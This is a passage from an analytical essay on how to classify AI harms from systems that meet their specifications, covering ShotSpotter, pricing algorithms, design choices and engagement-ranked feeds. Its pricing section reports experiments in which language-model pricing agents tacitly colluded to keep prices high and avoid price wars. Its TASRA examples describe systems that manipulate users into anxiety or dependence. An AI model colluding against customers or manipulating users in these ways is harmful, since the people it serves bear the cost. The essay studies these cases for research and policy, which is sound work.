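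The third case is ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, which Chicago's police began using in 2016. An evaluation by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares (2024) found that over the next six years it led to about 70 police dispatches a day, double the previous number. Since the same officers also answered emergency calls, they set off for those calls later, arrived later and were less likely to arrest anyone.

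Of the three cases, ShotSpotter best supports this view. The detector's specification did not cover other emergencies, and sending an officer to investigate gunfire is reasonable. The harm came from combining the detector with that dispatch practice in a police force with limited staff. The fault view explains the Starbucks case equally well, because the objective left out the workers' need for predictable hours. Scott and Yampolskiy attribute that case to negligence. Amazon's ranking may have had a similar omission, if it rewarded popularity without regard to accuracy.

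None of the three harms is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since in each case one organisation could have ended the harm by changing or removing its own system. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), some emergent behaviour comes from one AI agent together with its tools and environment, and some comes from the interaction of several agents. ShotSpotter resembles the first kind, although it is not an agent in the modern sense, while the jam in Mill Lane involves several systems. Calling both kinds of harm "systemic" hides the fact that they have different remedies.

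Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms by coding a random sample of 200 incidents from the database, allowing more than one mechanism per incident. AI failures contributed to 89 incidents, far more than any other mechanism, including integration harm. Another 48 incidents had too little information to distinguish harm by design from misuse.

These counts are weak evidence of how common integration harm is outside the database. Hoffmann warns that journalists favour striking events, so quieter harms of this kind may be underrepresented. Some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, never become separate incidents. The definition of AI failure includes biased output, so some of the 89 failures may involve systems that met their specifications. For example, a programme could predict patients' costs accurately, as its specification required, and still count as a failure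 because it passed over sicker patients.

Unintended harm is also hard to separate from harm by design. Hoffmann accepts that intention is a matter of degree, and that many incidents involve negligence or reckless disregard of obvious harm, which fall between unforeseeable and deliberate harm. Outsiders generally don't know how the developers and deployers reached their decisions, so they can't classify these incidents with certainty. Hoffmann therefore assumes that the harm in a doubtful case was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

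This rule is reasonable for a researcher who has only press reports, but it tends to add cases to integration harm. Naver, Coupang and Amazon India allegedly rigged their search rankings to favour their own products, and Hoffmann counts these cases as harm by design. In those cases, as in the vaccine audit, a ranking system promoted certain products and worked as the company had built it. They differ from the audit in what people believe the company wanted. An internal email could move a case from one category to the other, so the number of integration harms partly reflects how little outsiders know about companies' intentions.

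### Pricing algorithms

Pricing software offers a clearer test of this view, because economists can say what each program is supposed to do and can measure the harm to customers. When two firms agree to keep prices high, customers pay more than they would under competition, and pricing algorithms can produce the same result without any agreement.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this in a simulated market that they took from an earlier experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, and in every period each firm sets a price, p₁ or p₂. The number of units that firm 1 sells is

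100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The formula for firm 2 is the same with the prices exchanged. The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. A firm that lowers its price takes customers from its rival and also attracts some people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The formula gives these profits:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
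|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If the firms met only once, they would both charge about $1.47. At that price, neither could earn more by changing its own price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. Two independent firms would each earn more if both charged $1.92 instead of $1.47, but either could earn even more for one period by alone dropping its price to about $1.66.

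A firm that expects retaliation has less reason to cut its price. Suppose firm 1 cuts to $1.66, firm 2 responds, and both charge $1.47 in the next period. Firm 1 earns 41 and then 22, a total of 63, but it could have earned 68 over the two periods by leaving its price at $1.92. Even one period of competition makes the cut unprofitable, unless the firm cares much less about the next period than about this one.

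The algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiment had to discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. In a pricing game, the situation *s* could be the prices that both firms charged last time, and the action *a* is the price to charge now. The program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit, and after each period it replaces that estimate with

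(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × the highest Q in the next situation].

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the future counts. The program usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another. Suppose it cuts its price to $1.66 and earns a high immediate profit. If the other program then lowers its own price, the next situation has a low value, which enters the formula through the last term and reduces the estimate for the cut. With enough repetitions, both programs can learn to keep prices high and to respond to a price cut by lowering their own.

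Calvano and colleagues found that their pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, with punishments that eased over several periods. Each program worked correctly, because its task was to increase its own firm's profit and it did. The harm to customers appeared only when the two learned together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a similar but more general danger, in which systems that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops that are hard to predict.

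Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit a firm that uses it. Fish and colleagues therefore replaced the Q-learning programs with language models, which have neither drawback because their developers have already trained them on large amounts of text. They used GPT-4 in their main experiment. In each of 300 periods, each model received its own firm's sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. The models could communicate only through their prices. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or whether the competitor was a computer.

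Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. One set repeated that profit was the main goal, while the other reminded the model that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The reminder about undercutting produced an average price of $1.69 over the last 50 periods. The profit instructions produced substantially higher prices, with total profits close to those of a monopolist. In February 2026 they gave the profit instructions to the newer GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, and the average profit was 27, compared with 22 under competition and 34 under monopoly. Their 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in several models from Anthropic and Google.

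Part of the explanation seems to be that the models tried to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plan with a warning against price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the warnings influenced prices, but it doesn't show where in training the caution came from.

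Other experiments have found related behaviour outside this market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that competed to supply several goods divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also tested auctions, where models reminded of the benefits of low bids often bid far below an item's value. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) examines ways to reduce such collusion. Following Fish and colleagues, it defines autonomous collusion as high prices that algorithms reach without people explicitly designing them to collude, as distinct from a conspiracy that people carry out with software.

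The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), which examined local markets with two competing stations. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the study found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern closely fits the emergent explanation, because a program that simply charged too much should have raised margins even when only one station used it.

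The German result does not show how the software kept margins high. It may have learned to punish price cuts, as the Q-learning programs did, but software can also raise prices in other ways. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, prices rise for all of them. On Amazon, Musolff (2022) found repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion. These patterns are suggestive, but prices alone cannot show what the programs learned.

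Most of the research also concerns markets with only two firms. Theory and laboratory experiments with people both indicate that collusion becomes harder as the number of firms grows, so the results may not extend to a marketplace with dozens of sellers. But Fish and colleagues cite evidence that the AI-related share of pricing jobs has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Markups also grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although these firms may differ from others in many ways. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. Software therefore probably raises prices in some real markets, but researchers have not yet shown that it does so by learning to collude on its own.

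Even so, the pricing research is the best support for treating these harms as a separate class. Each firm could verify and validate its software and be satisfied with the result, since it wanted higher profit. The cost falls on customers, who had no part in writing the specification. Yet the harm in the German case appears to fail the structural test. If margins rise only when both stations use the software, either station could probably end the harm by dropping it, as any one firm could in the wider version of Mill Lane, though neither station has much reason to.

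Fish and colleagues came close to running that test directly when they had a model with the profit instructions compete against one with the reminder about undercutting. The first model charged less than it did against a copy of itself, but both still charged more than the competitive price, so changing one agent reduced the harm without removing it.

### Who can act when no part is faulty

Critics can object that this view leaves nobody responsible for putting things right. Each delivery firm can show that its planner passed its tests, and each petrol station can say that it only bought software. Competition law has a similar gap, because it generally requires an agreement between firms, and the petrol stations may have had no intention to collude.

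Kroll and colleagues defend the system view, but they recognise that responsibility can disappear when many people contribute to a system, or when an organisation treats its failures as inevitable and unpredictable. Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame for a much larger system.

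The best reply is that people can control a harm without having caused it. The council did not send the vans down Mill Lane, but it can limit how many go there. An online marketplace can likewise change its rules for sellers, and economists have studied how such rules might protect customers from Q-learning programs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect remedies for structural risks to require collective action of this sort, and they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent. They also admit that this is demanding, because the parties must agree on the problem and on limits, and must be able to detect and punish anyone who breaks them. No higher authority can make countries do so.

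The objection is much weaker for integration harms because one organisation usually decides to deploy the system. Hoffmann recommends that deployers assess the likely effects beforehand and consult the people affected. Starbucks could have asked its staff about their schedules, and Chicago's police could have estimated how many officers 70 dispatches a day would occupy. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* recommends that developers and deployers plan for all six mechanisms and that governments set up a system for reporting incidents.

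An organisation can also decide in advance who must act. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the engineers who keep large websites running. These engineers agree with management on an "error budget", a limit on acceptable failure, and can delay new features when the site exceeds it, no matter who caused the failures. This works partly because the company loses money when its site is down. Kroll and colleagues concede that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the pressure has to come from outside the firm. This applies to pricing software, because the firm profits from the harm.

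Some of that pressure may come from prosecutors. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. He added that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This would make each firm responsible for finding out what its software does, even if the harm also depends on a rival's software.

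A firm that tries to comply may still not know what to change. Fish and colleagues instructed their models to give early profits more weight than later ones, which in theory should make the threat of retaliation less effective and lower prices. The average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685, and concern about price wars appeared more often in the models' plans than before. The firm would have to test its software against the programs its competitors are likely to use and monitor prices after release. It would then know whether its software was raising prices, and would have to decide whether to keep it.

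## The view that known side effects are design choices

A firm may discover that its pricing software is raising prices and leave it running, even though it never wanted customers to pay more. People who classify such harms as design choices think the firm has still decided that customers will pay the higher prices, because it knows what the software does and could change it.

### What the word "unintended" leaves out

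*Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) describes a coffee shop conversation between a feminist scholar and a smart city enthusiast. He is excited about controlling traffic centrally so that ambulances can get through faster. She raises the mass surveillance this would allow, the danger that one hack could disable a whole city, and the long wait patients would still face at the hospital. He replies, "Sure. There are always unintended consequences," and sits back in his chair.

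She has just told him about these consequences, so he can hardly mean that nobody foresaw them. Parvin and Pollock argue that people in technology often use the phrase for effects that they could anticipate but regard as somebody else's job. The enthusiast says that surveillance is a question for policymakers and that hospitals have a separate budget. Parvin and Pollock call this the "angel trick", because an angel who only carries out God's orders in a small domain can know about trouble elsewhere and disclaim any power over it. Someone decided how small the domain should be, so the disclaimer is less modest than it looks. The delivery firm's engineers could likewise say that children's safety on Mill Lane is the council's business.

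The phrase is also convenient for critics, who can use it to expose a harm without accusing anyone. But the conversation is a composite of the authors' own encounters, so it shows how people can use the phrase, not how often they do. Parvin and Pollock accept that outsiders can't know what designers intended, but they think outsiders can still challenge the claim that nobody could have anticipated the result.

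A harm may also look unintended because a writer has considered the wrong person's intentions. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, warned that malfunctions could cause serious harm even when users did not intend any. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied that the report did not make clear whose intentions and responsibilities mattered. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot a system's flaws, but once a kind of failure is known to occur in use, developers can foresee it even if it surprises every user it affects.

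Dobbe's argument is about malfunctions, but it applies at least as well to systems that meet their specifications, because their users see nothing go wrong. The argument is weaker when the developer is far from the setting where the system is used. Dobbe notes in the same paper that outsourcing software separates the programmers from the people who understand where it will run. A company that sells a general-purpose model may know much less than a ward nurse about what the model will do in a hospital. Anyone who claims that a harm was foreseen therefore has to show this for each party, rather than assume that the developer knew.

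The bluntest statement of the view comes from a debate about existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complained that "accident" suggests an unpredictable effect and "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger expected something in between, in which fairly selfish people accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Krueger answered "A known side-effect is not an accident" when Steven Byrnes, another participant, asked what to call a case in which an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on.

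Most people seem to go further and call a known side effect intentional. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and starts the programme. In the version where the programme would harm the environment, 82% of readers said the chairman harmed it intentionally. In the version where it would help, 77% said he did not help intentionally. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a wider gap, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 92.5% saying the help was not.

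These results show that "unintentional" is an odd word for a harm that somebody expected and ignored, at least when the story states both facts. They also show why ordinary judgements of intention are a poor basis for a taxonomy. The chairman knows as much and cares as little in both stories, so readers' answers seem to depend partly on whether they disapprove of the result. A taxonomy based on what he knew and then did would treat the two decisions alike.

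### "Worse than expected" and "willful indifference"

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the harms that AI does to whole societies partly by what the technology's creators knew. The first question in its decision tree is whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm comes from a diffusion of responsibility, as in the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. If there is such a group, the next question is whether it expected the technology to have a major impact. If it did not, the harm is classified as "bigger than expected".

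If a group expected a major impact but not a substantial risk to society, the tree classifies the harm as "worse than expected". If it expected the risk but did not intend to harm anyone, the case is "willful indifference". The remaining branches are for criminals and states that use AI as a weapon.

Critch and Russell illustrate "worse than expected" with an imaginary email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains them to the user. It might suggest that the user arrive late at Julia's party and not mention earlier plans with Kevin, since Julia could be jealous. The assistant learns from whether users send its drafts, and users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. The creators wish they had asked users how they were feeling about their email.

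"TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" illustrates willful indifference with a fictional company called X-corp, whose automated experiments find that it gains users when its existing users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. Outside auditors find no fault, but they can't make sense of the software.

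Both systems do what their objectives reward, and both harm people by making them depend on the product. The cases differ in what people inside the company knew and how they responded. The email company would be classed as willfully indifferent if, for example, somebody found a survey from its second year in which users reported growing anxiety, and minutes of a meeting where managers discussed the survey and decided to change nothing. A magazine article with the same warning would not be enough, because the managers may never have read it.

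X-corp is not as clear a case as Critch and Russell suggest. The employees complained about missing checks, which is different from telling managers that users were being hurt. The managers were indifferent, but the tree's classification depends on whether they expected a substantial risk, and the story doesn't make that entirely clear. The audit doesn't show that they were blameless either, since the auditors could not interpret what they were auditing.

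The tree's label, "willful indifference", also fits badly in the opposite case, where a company expects a substantial risk, spends years reducing it, and goes ahead because it sincerely believes the benefits are greater. Such a company is not indifferent. "Design choice" is a better name for the category because it requires only that people knew about the effect and went ahead.

### How a side effect becomes a choice

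The tree gives one answer for each case, but what a company knows can change while its product is in use. Suppose a company makes a revision app for secondary schools. The app's objective is to increase the number of practice questions pupils answer each week, and it chooses when to send them reminders. It learns that late-evening reminders work well.

| Date | What happens | How to classify the sleep lost from then on |
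|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | The company launches the app after a trial in which pupils answered 12% more questions. Nobody measured sleep. | Unintended side effect, unforeseen |
| 14 January 2025 | A support manager reports 60 complaints from parents about reminders after 10 p.m. | Unintended side effect, suspected |
| 10 March 2025 | An internal experiment finds that late reminders cost pupils 22 minutes of sleep on each school night. The head of product reads the result. | Unintended side effect, known |
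| 7 April 2025 | Engineers propose ending reminders at 9 p.m., which would reduce the number of questions answered by 3%. The head of product rejects the change. | Design choice, still unintended |

The software met its specification and worked the same way on all four dates. A pupil who lost sleep in October and again in May suffered the same harm from the same kind of reminder, but only the May loss was a design choice, because only that loss came after the decision in April. If a database has a single entry for the app, that entry therefore needs to include either a date for the classification or two separate harms.

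The four weeks between the experiment and the decision are harder to classify. The head of product knew about the harm and had not yet stopped it, but a sensible manager might want to check the result and ask what a fix would cost. Never replying would at some point have amounted to deciding to keep the reminders, though it is hard to say exactly when. Four weeks seems tolerable for lost sleep, but it would be far too long for a more dangerous fault such as faulty brakes.

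Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, grounds this argument in how engineers build machine-learning systems. Hilbert describes five layers of human decisions. People choose the objective, the training, the setting in which the system runs, and the instructions users give it. In the fifth layer, after release, they either correct what the system does or ratify it, as the head of product did with the late reminders on 7 April. Hilbert compares a company's duty after release to that of the parents in one cyberbullying case, who had to supervise their child's conduct online once they learned it was harmful.

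Hilbert also argues that the chain of human intention from objective to output never breaks, because people choose the objective of every machine-learning system. Taken alone, this argument would make even malfunctions design choices, since a system that malfunctions also has an objective that somebody chose. It would also make the lost sleep a design choice in September, when the company had chosen to reward practice questions but not to make anyone lose sleep. Hilbert avoids this by grading responsibility according to how specific each person's intention was and how far they could foresee the result. The company's responsibility for the revision app's effects therefore depends on what it intended and could foresee at each date.

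### Accidents, hindsight and ordinary costs

Several commenters on Krueger's post denied that "accident" excuses anyone. Byrnes imagined a driver who shuts their eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Rob Bensinger worried that if a word such as "recklessness" replaced "accident", researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning was not about them.

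Krueger agreed that Shah had a good point and said the main problem was treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. Byrnes agreed that this was a bad way to divide existential risks. The remaining disagreement was mostly about what "accident" suggests to listeners, and the critics are at least as persuasive as Krueger on that question. But their broad use of the word doesn't help with classification, because if "accident" covers both the sleep lost in October and the sleep lost in May, anyone classifying the harms needs another term to distinguish them.

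Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. After a disaster, investigators look for a memo that predicted it and often find one. Suppose the app company's staff write 40 memos a year warning of possible harms, and two turn out to be right. A manager who read any one of them had reason to think it had about a 5% chance of being right. Once the harm has happened, the correct memo looks like proof that the manager knew, because nobody goes back to read the 38 that were wrong.

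A lone warning is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, unless something made it stand out at the time. The March experiment is much stronger evidence because it measured a harm that was already occurring. Documents written before the outcome can also show that decision-makers knew more than hindsight suggests. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1972 that military and civilian specialists had told American presidents in detail where each step into the Vietnam War would lead. Many Americans had believed that the presidents stumbled into the war, with each step seeming to promise success. Internal research has begun to serve a similar purpose in lawsuits against social media companies.

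Another objection is that every design has known side effects. Scott Alexander made a version of it on the blog Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, while attacking the management theorist Stafford Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). Alexander wrote that New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but that this is obviously not their purpose. In the blog's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, one reader defended the slogan by arguing that anyone who continues a system with known outcomes tacitly accepts them as its real purpose. Alexander replied to a similar comment that this makes the word "purpose" incoherent, because it leaves no way to distinguish the bus system from an imaginary department that exists to emit carbon dioxide and whose pipes a few people happen to use as a road for motorcycles.

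Alexander is right about purposes, but a design choice doesn't have to be a purpose. The head of product was not trying to make pupils tired. One could still object that if accepting a known harm is enough to make it a design choice, nearly every bus, medicine and staircase involves a design choice to hurt somebody.

On this view, doctors who prescribe a medicine with known side effects do, in a sense, choose those effects, and they have usually chosen well. Calling the effects a choice only moves the debate from whether anyone knew about the harm to whether the benefits justify it. The revision app is hard to defend on those terms. With the 9 p.m. limit, a pupil who answers 100 questions a week would have answered 97 and slept nearly two hours more. The company also never told parents about the 22 minutes, whereas patients can read about a medicine's side effects in its leaflet. If the only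 remedy had been to withdraw the app, keeping it would still have been a choice, though possibly a reasonable one.

### When nobody has the whole picture

Information in a large organisation is often spread among many people, so no one person has all of it. Suppose the company had never run the March experiment. The support team had the parents' complaints, the data team had charts showing a burst of activity at 11 p.m., and the sales staff had heard from teachers about tired pupils. Nobody combined these facts, which together pointed to the harm.

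*Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a legal method for tracing fault in AI systems, draws on the principle that a corporation's knowledge is the sum of what its separate parts know. It argues that an AI developer can't claim ignorance of risks identified in its system's logs, just as a drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable if it was predictable from the company's own clinical data. Treating a company's knowledge as this sum may be a good rule for liability, because otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its teams from sharing information.

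The view is less convincing as a rule for classification. If nobody at the company had connected the complaints with the charts, nobody had weighed sleep against practice questions, and it would be strange to say the company had chosen between them. *Operational Agency* goes further and suggests treating developers as if they knew the risks reflected in their training data. For a language model trained on much of the internet, almost every harm would then count as "known" before launch, and the difference between September and April would disappear.

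But a classification that depends on actual knowledge gives companies a reason not to look for harms. A manager who suspected what the March experiment would find could cancel it, and the lost sleep would remain an unintended side effect until someone measured it. Lange (2026) offers a way to deal with this in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, arguing that developers of AI assistants that people come to rely on owe their users duties like those of a trustee, including loyalty and care. Lange derives from these duties a need to monitor for harms across users as a whole. A developer can breach such a duty even if no user has come to harm, so a developer that had not looked for harms could not use a lack of findings as a defence.

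The same distinction applies to the revision app, though it may not be the kind of assistant Lange has in mind. Cancelling the experiment would be a choice about monitoring, and a classifier could record it as one without claiming that the manager knew about the 22 minutes. Critch and Russell similarly suggest that technology companies with many users should keep accounts of how their products affect people's well-being, and that outsiders should examine the companies continually, as they do food and drug companies. Such an account would probably have shown the app company, before the first term was over, that its pupils were losing sleep.

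## Whether ranking for engagement causes the harm

The company behind the revision app could measure how much sleep its pupils lost, but it is much harder to establish whether a real social media feed causes harm. Many people believe that ranking posts by engagement makes users angrier and more hostile to political opponents, and all three views assume that the system causes the harm. If users would be just as hostile without the ranking, its objective has no fault to correct, and a company that keeps the ranking hasn't chosen the hostility.

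Researchers have tested this by changing which posts people see. Ranking by engagement seems to promote hostile political posts, which can shift people's feelings slightly. But switching the ranking off has had little effect on people's attitudes.

### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform has far more posts than anyone can read, so its software first narrows them to a few hundred candidates for each user. It then estimates the probability that the user will like each candidate, comment on it, share it or respond in some other way. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

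score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The probabilities come from machine learning. As the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the software looks at how similar users have responded to similar posts. The weights, by contrast, are numbers that people choose. Further rules then adjust the order, for instance to stop one prolific friend from filling the feed. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, and it followed the same steps, as Narayanan describes in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

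Companies rank posts by predicted engagement as a proxy for whether users will come back next month and see more advertisements. A company can't tell how much one post contributed to a user's return, but it can see at once whether the user commented on it. The predictions are poor for any one person, and on most platforms people engage with less than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Over millions of users, however, the predictions are accurate enough to affect which posts spread.

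A feed ranked for engagement meets its specification when the highest-scoring posts come first. An abusive comment adds as much to a post's score as a thankful one.

### Facebook's weights

In late 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less. The company responded in January 2018 with a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", to favour posts from friends, family and groups. The change was an attempt to correct an earlier proxy. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, said that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing the time people spent on the platform and undervaluing their interactions with one another.

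*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Rachel Metz that drew on internal documents, lists the points Facebook assigned to interactions in the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", earned 5, as did a reshare with no added text. A reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment earned 30, although it needed only about five different words to qualify. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

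Suppose a calm post gets 200 likes and 4 long comments, while an angry post gets 40 likes, 30 angry reactions and 20 long comments.

| | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Points from likes (1 each) | 200 | 40 |
| Points from angry reactions (5 each) | 0 | 150 |
| Points from longer comments (30 each) | 120 | 600 |
| **Total** | **320** | **790** |
| Total if an angry reaction earns 1.5 | 320 | 685 |
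| Total if an angry reaction earns 0 | 320 | 640 |

Facebook applied the weights to predicted probabilities rather than counts, but the posts would rank in the same order. If the figures came from showing each post to 1,000 similar users, the predicted scores for the next such user would be 0.32 and 0.79.

Comments account for most of the gap. Even if anger earned no points, the angry post would stay ahead unless a comment were worth less than 10 points. The multiplier for closeness could reverse the order. If only strangers responded to the angry post, its 790 points would fall to 237. The calm post would then come first, as the company presumably hoped, if its readers were friends whose responses counted in full.

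Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and it studied how likes and comments affected how much people posted. This was a form of validation, and more than the delivery firm did. But Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the documents do not mention any questions about the content of posts or comments. The survey could show that people valued comments from friends without showing what kind of post would attract the most comments.

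By September 2020 Facebook had cut the weight of an angry reaction to 1.5, and it planned to reduce the weight to zero from around 1 October. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, according to the company's data scientists, and were as active as before. The angry post in the table ranks above the calm one at all three weights, but many posts are separated by smaller margins, which a change in weight can reverse. If the angry post had received 6 longer comments instead of 20, cutting the weight would have lowered its score from 370 points to 220, below the calm one.

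This is good evidence for the fault view, because changing the objective reduced the harm while the users and their networks stayed much the same. But the public accounts give no sample sizes. Facebook also planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments at about the same time, so the change to the anger weight may not have caused the whole improvement.

Reason (2021) objected that the "love" reaction had carried the same weight as "angry", and that people used "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook singled out anger, but it doesn't show that the weight was harmless. Facebook's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and those posts gained from the weight no matter how often people used "love" on other posts.

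The formula may also have changed what people wrote. In an internal note from April 2019, Facebook staff recorded complaints from European political parties that they had to post far more negative material than before to get attention. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. This is only an estimate, and parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own tactics. If it is roughly right, some of the harm came from competition between parties that were all responding to the same ranking. A party that stopped posting attacks would have lost some of its audience to its rivals, so this part of the harm comes close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of a structural risk.

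Engineers who try to correct such a system can also make it worse. Facebook cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight of comments high. Narayanan suspects that posts designed to provoke comments did even better afterwards, though no public document confirms this. Nieman Lab reported that demoting particular posts sometimes failed too, because a few had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

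### What ranking does to a feed's content

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

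The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). The SD is based on how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about the political group they opposed, by 0.17 SD. If the answers followed a bell curve, an average tweet from the algorithm would rank at about the 43rd percentile of chronological tweets for how readers felt about that group. This is a small effect for one tweet, although people may read dozens in a day.

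Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. Engagement therefore seems to have been a tolerable proxy for what people said they wanted on most subjects, but on politics it led the algorithm to choose tweets that users engaged with but liked less. The fault view predicts this kind of gap between objective and preference. The gap is unlikely to come only from users' choice of whom to follow, since the comparison used the accounts each person already followed.

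However, the algorithm also influenced the chronological feed. Users may have followed some accounts because the algorithm had recommended them, and people may have learned to write the sort of tweet it promoted. Both would make the audit underestimate the total effect of ranking. On the other hand, participants reported their feelings straight after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not have lasted. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

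### What a feed does to attitudes

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 to test whether hostile posts have effects beyond the moment. Affective polarization means hostility towards people in the opposing party. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four. For seven days, a browser extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added flagged posts to others'. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

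Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but the two changes went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, though not in the survey afterwards.

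The experiment gives good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their political opponents, but it does not show that engagement ranking put those posts in the feed. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but the hostile ones attracted no more than moderate political posts did. An engagement objective might therefore increase hostility mainly by promoting political posts of every kind. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's algorithm favoured the more hostile political tweets, though they measured hostility differently and studied the platform more than a year earlier.

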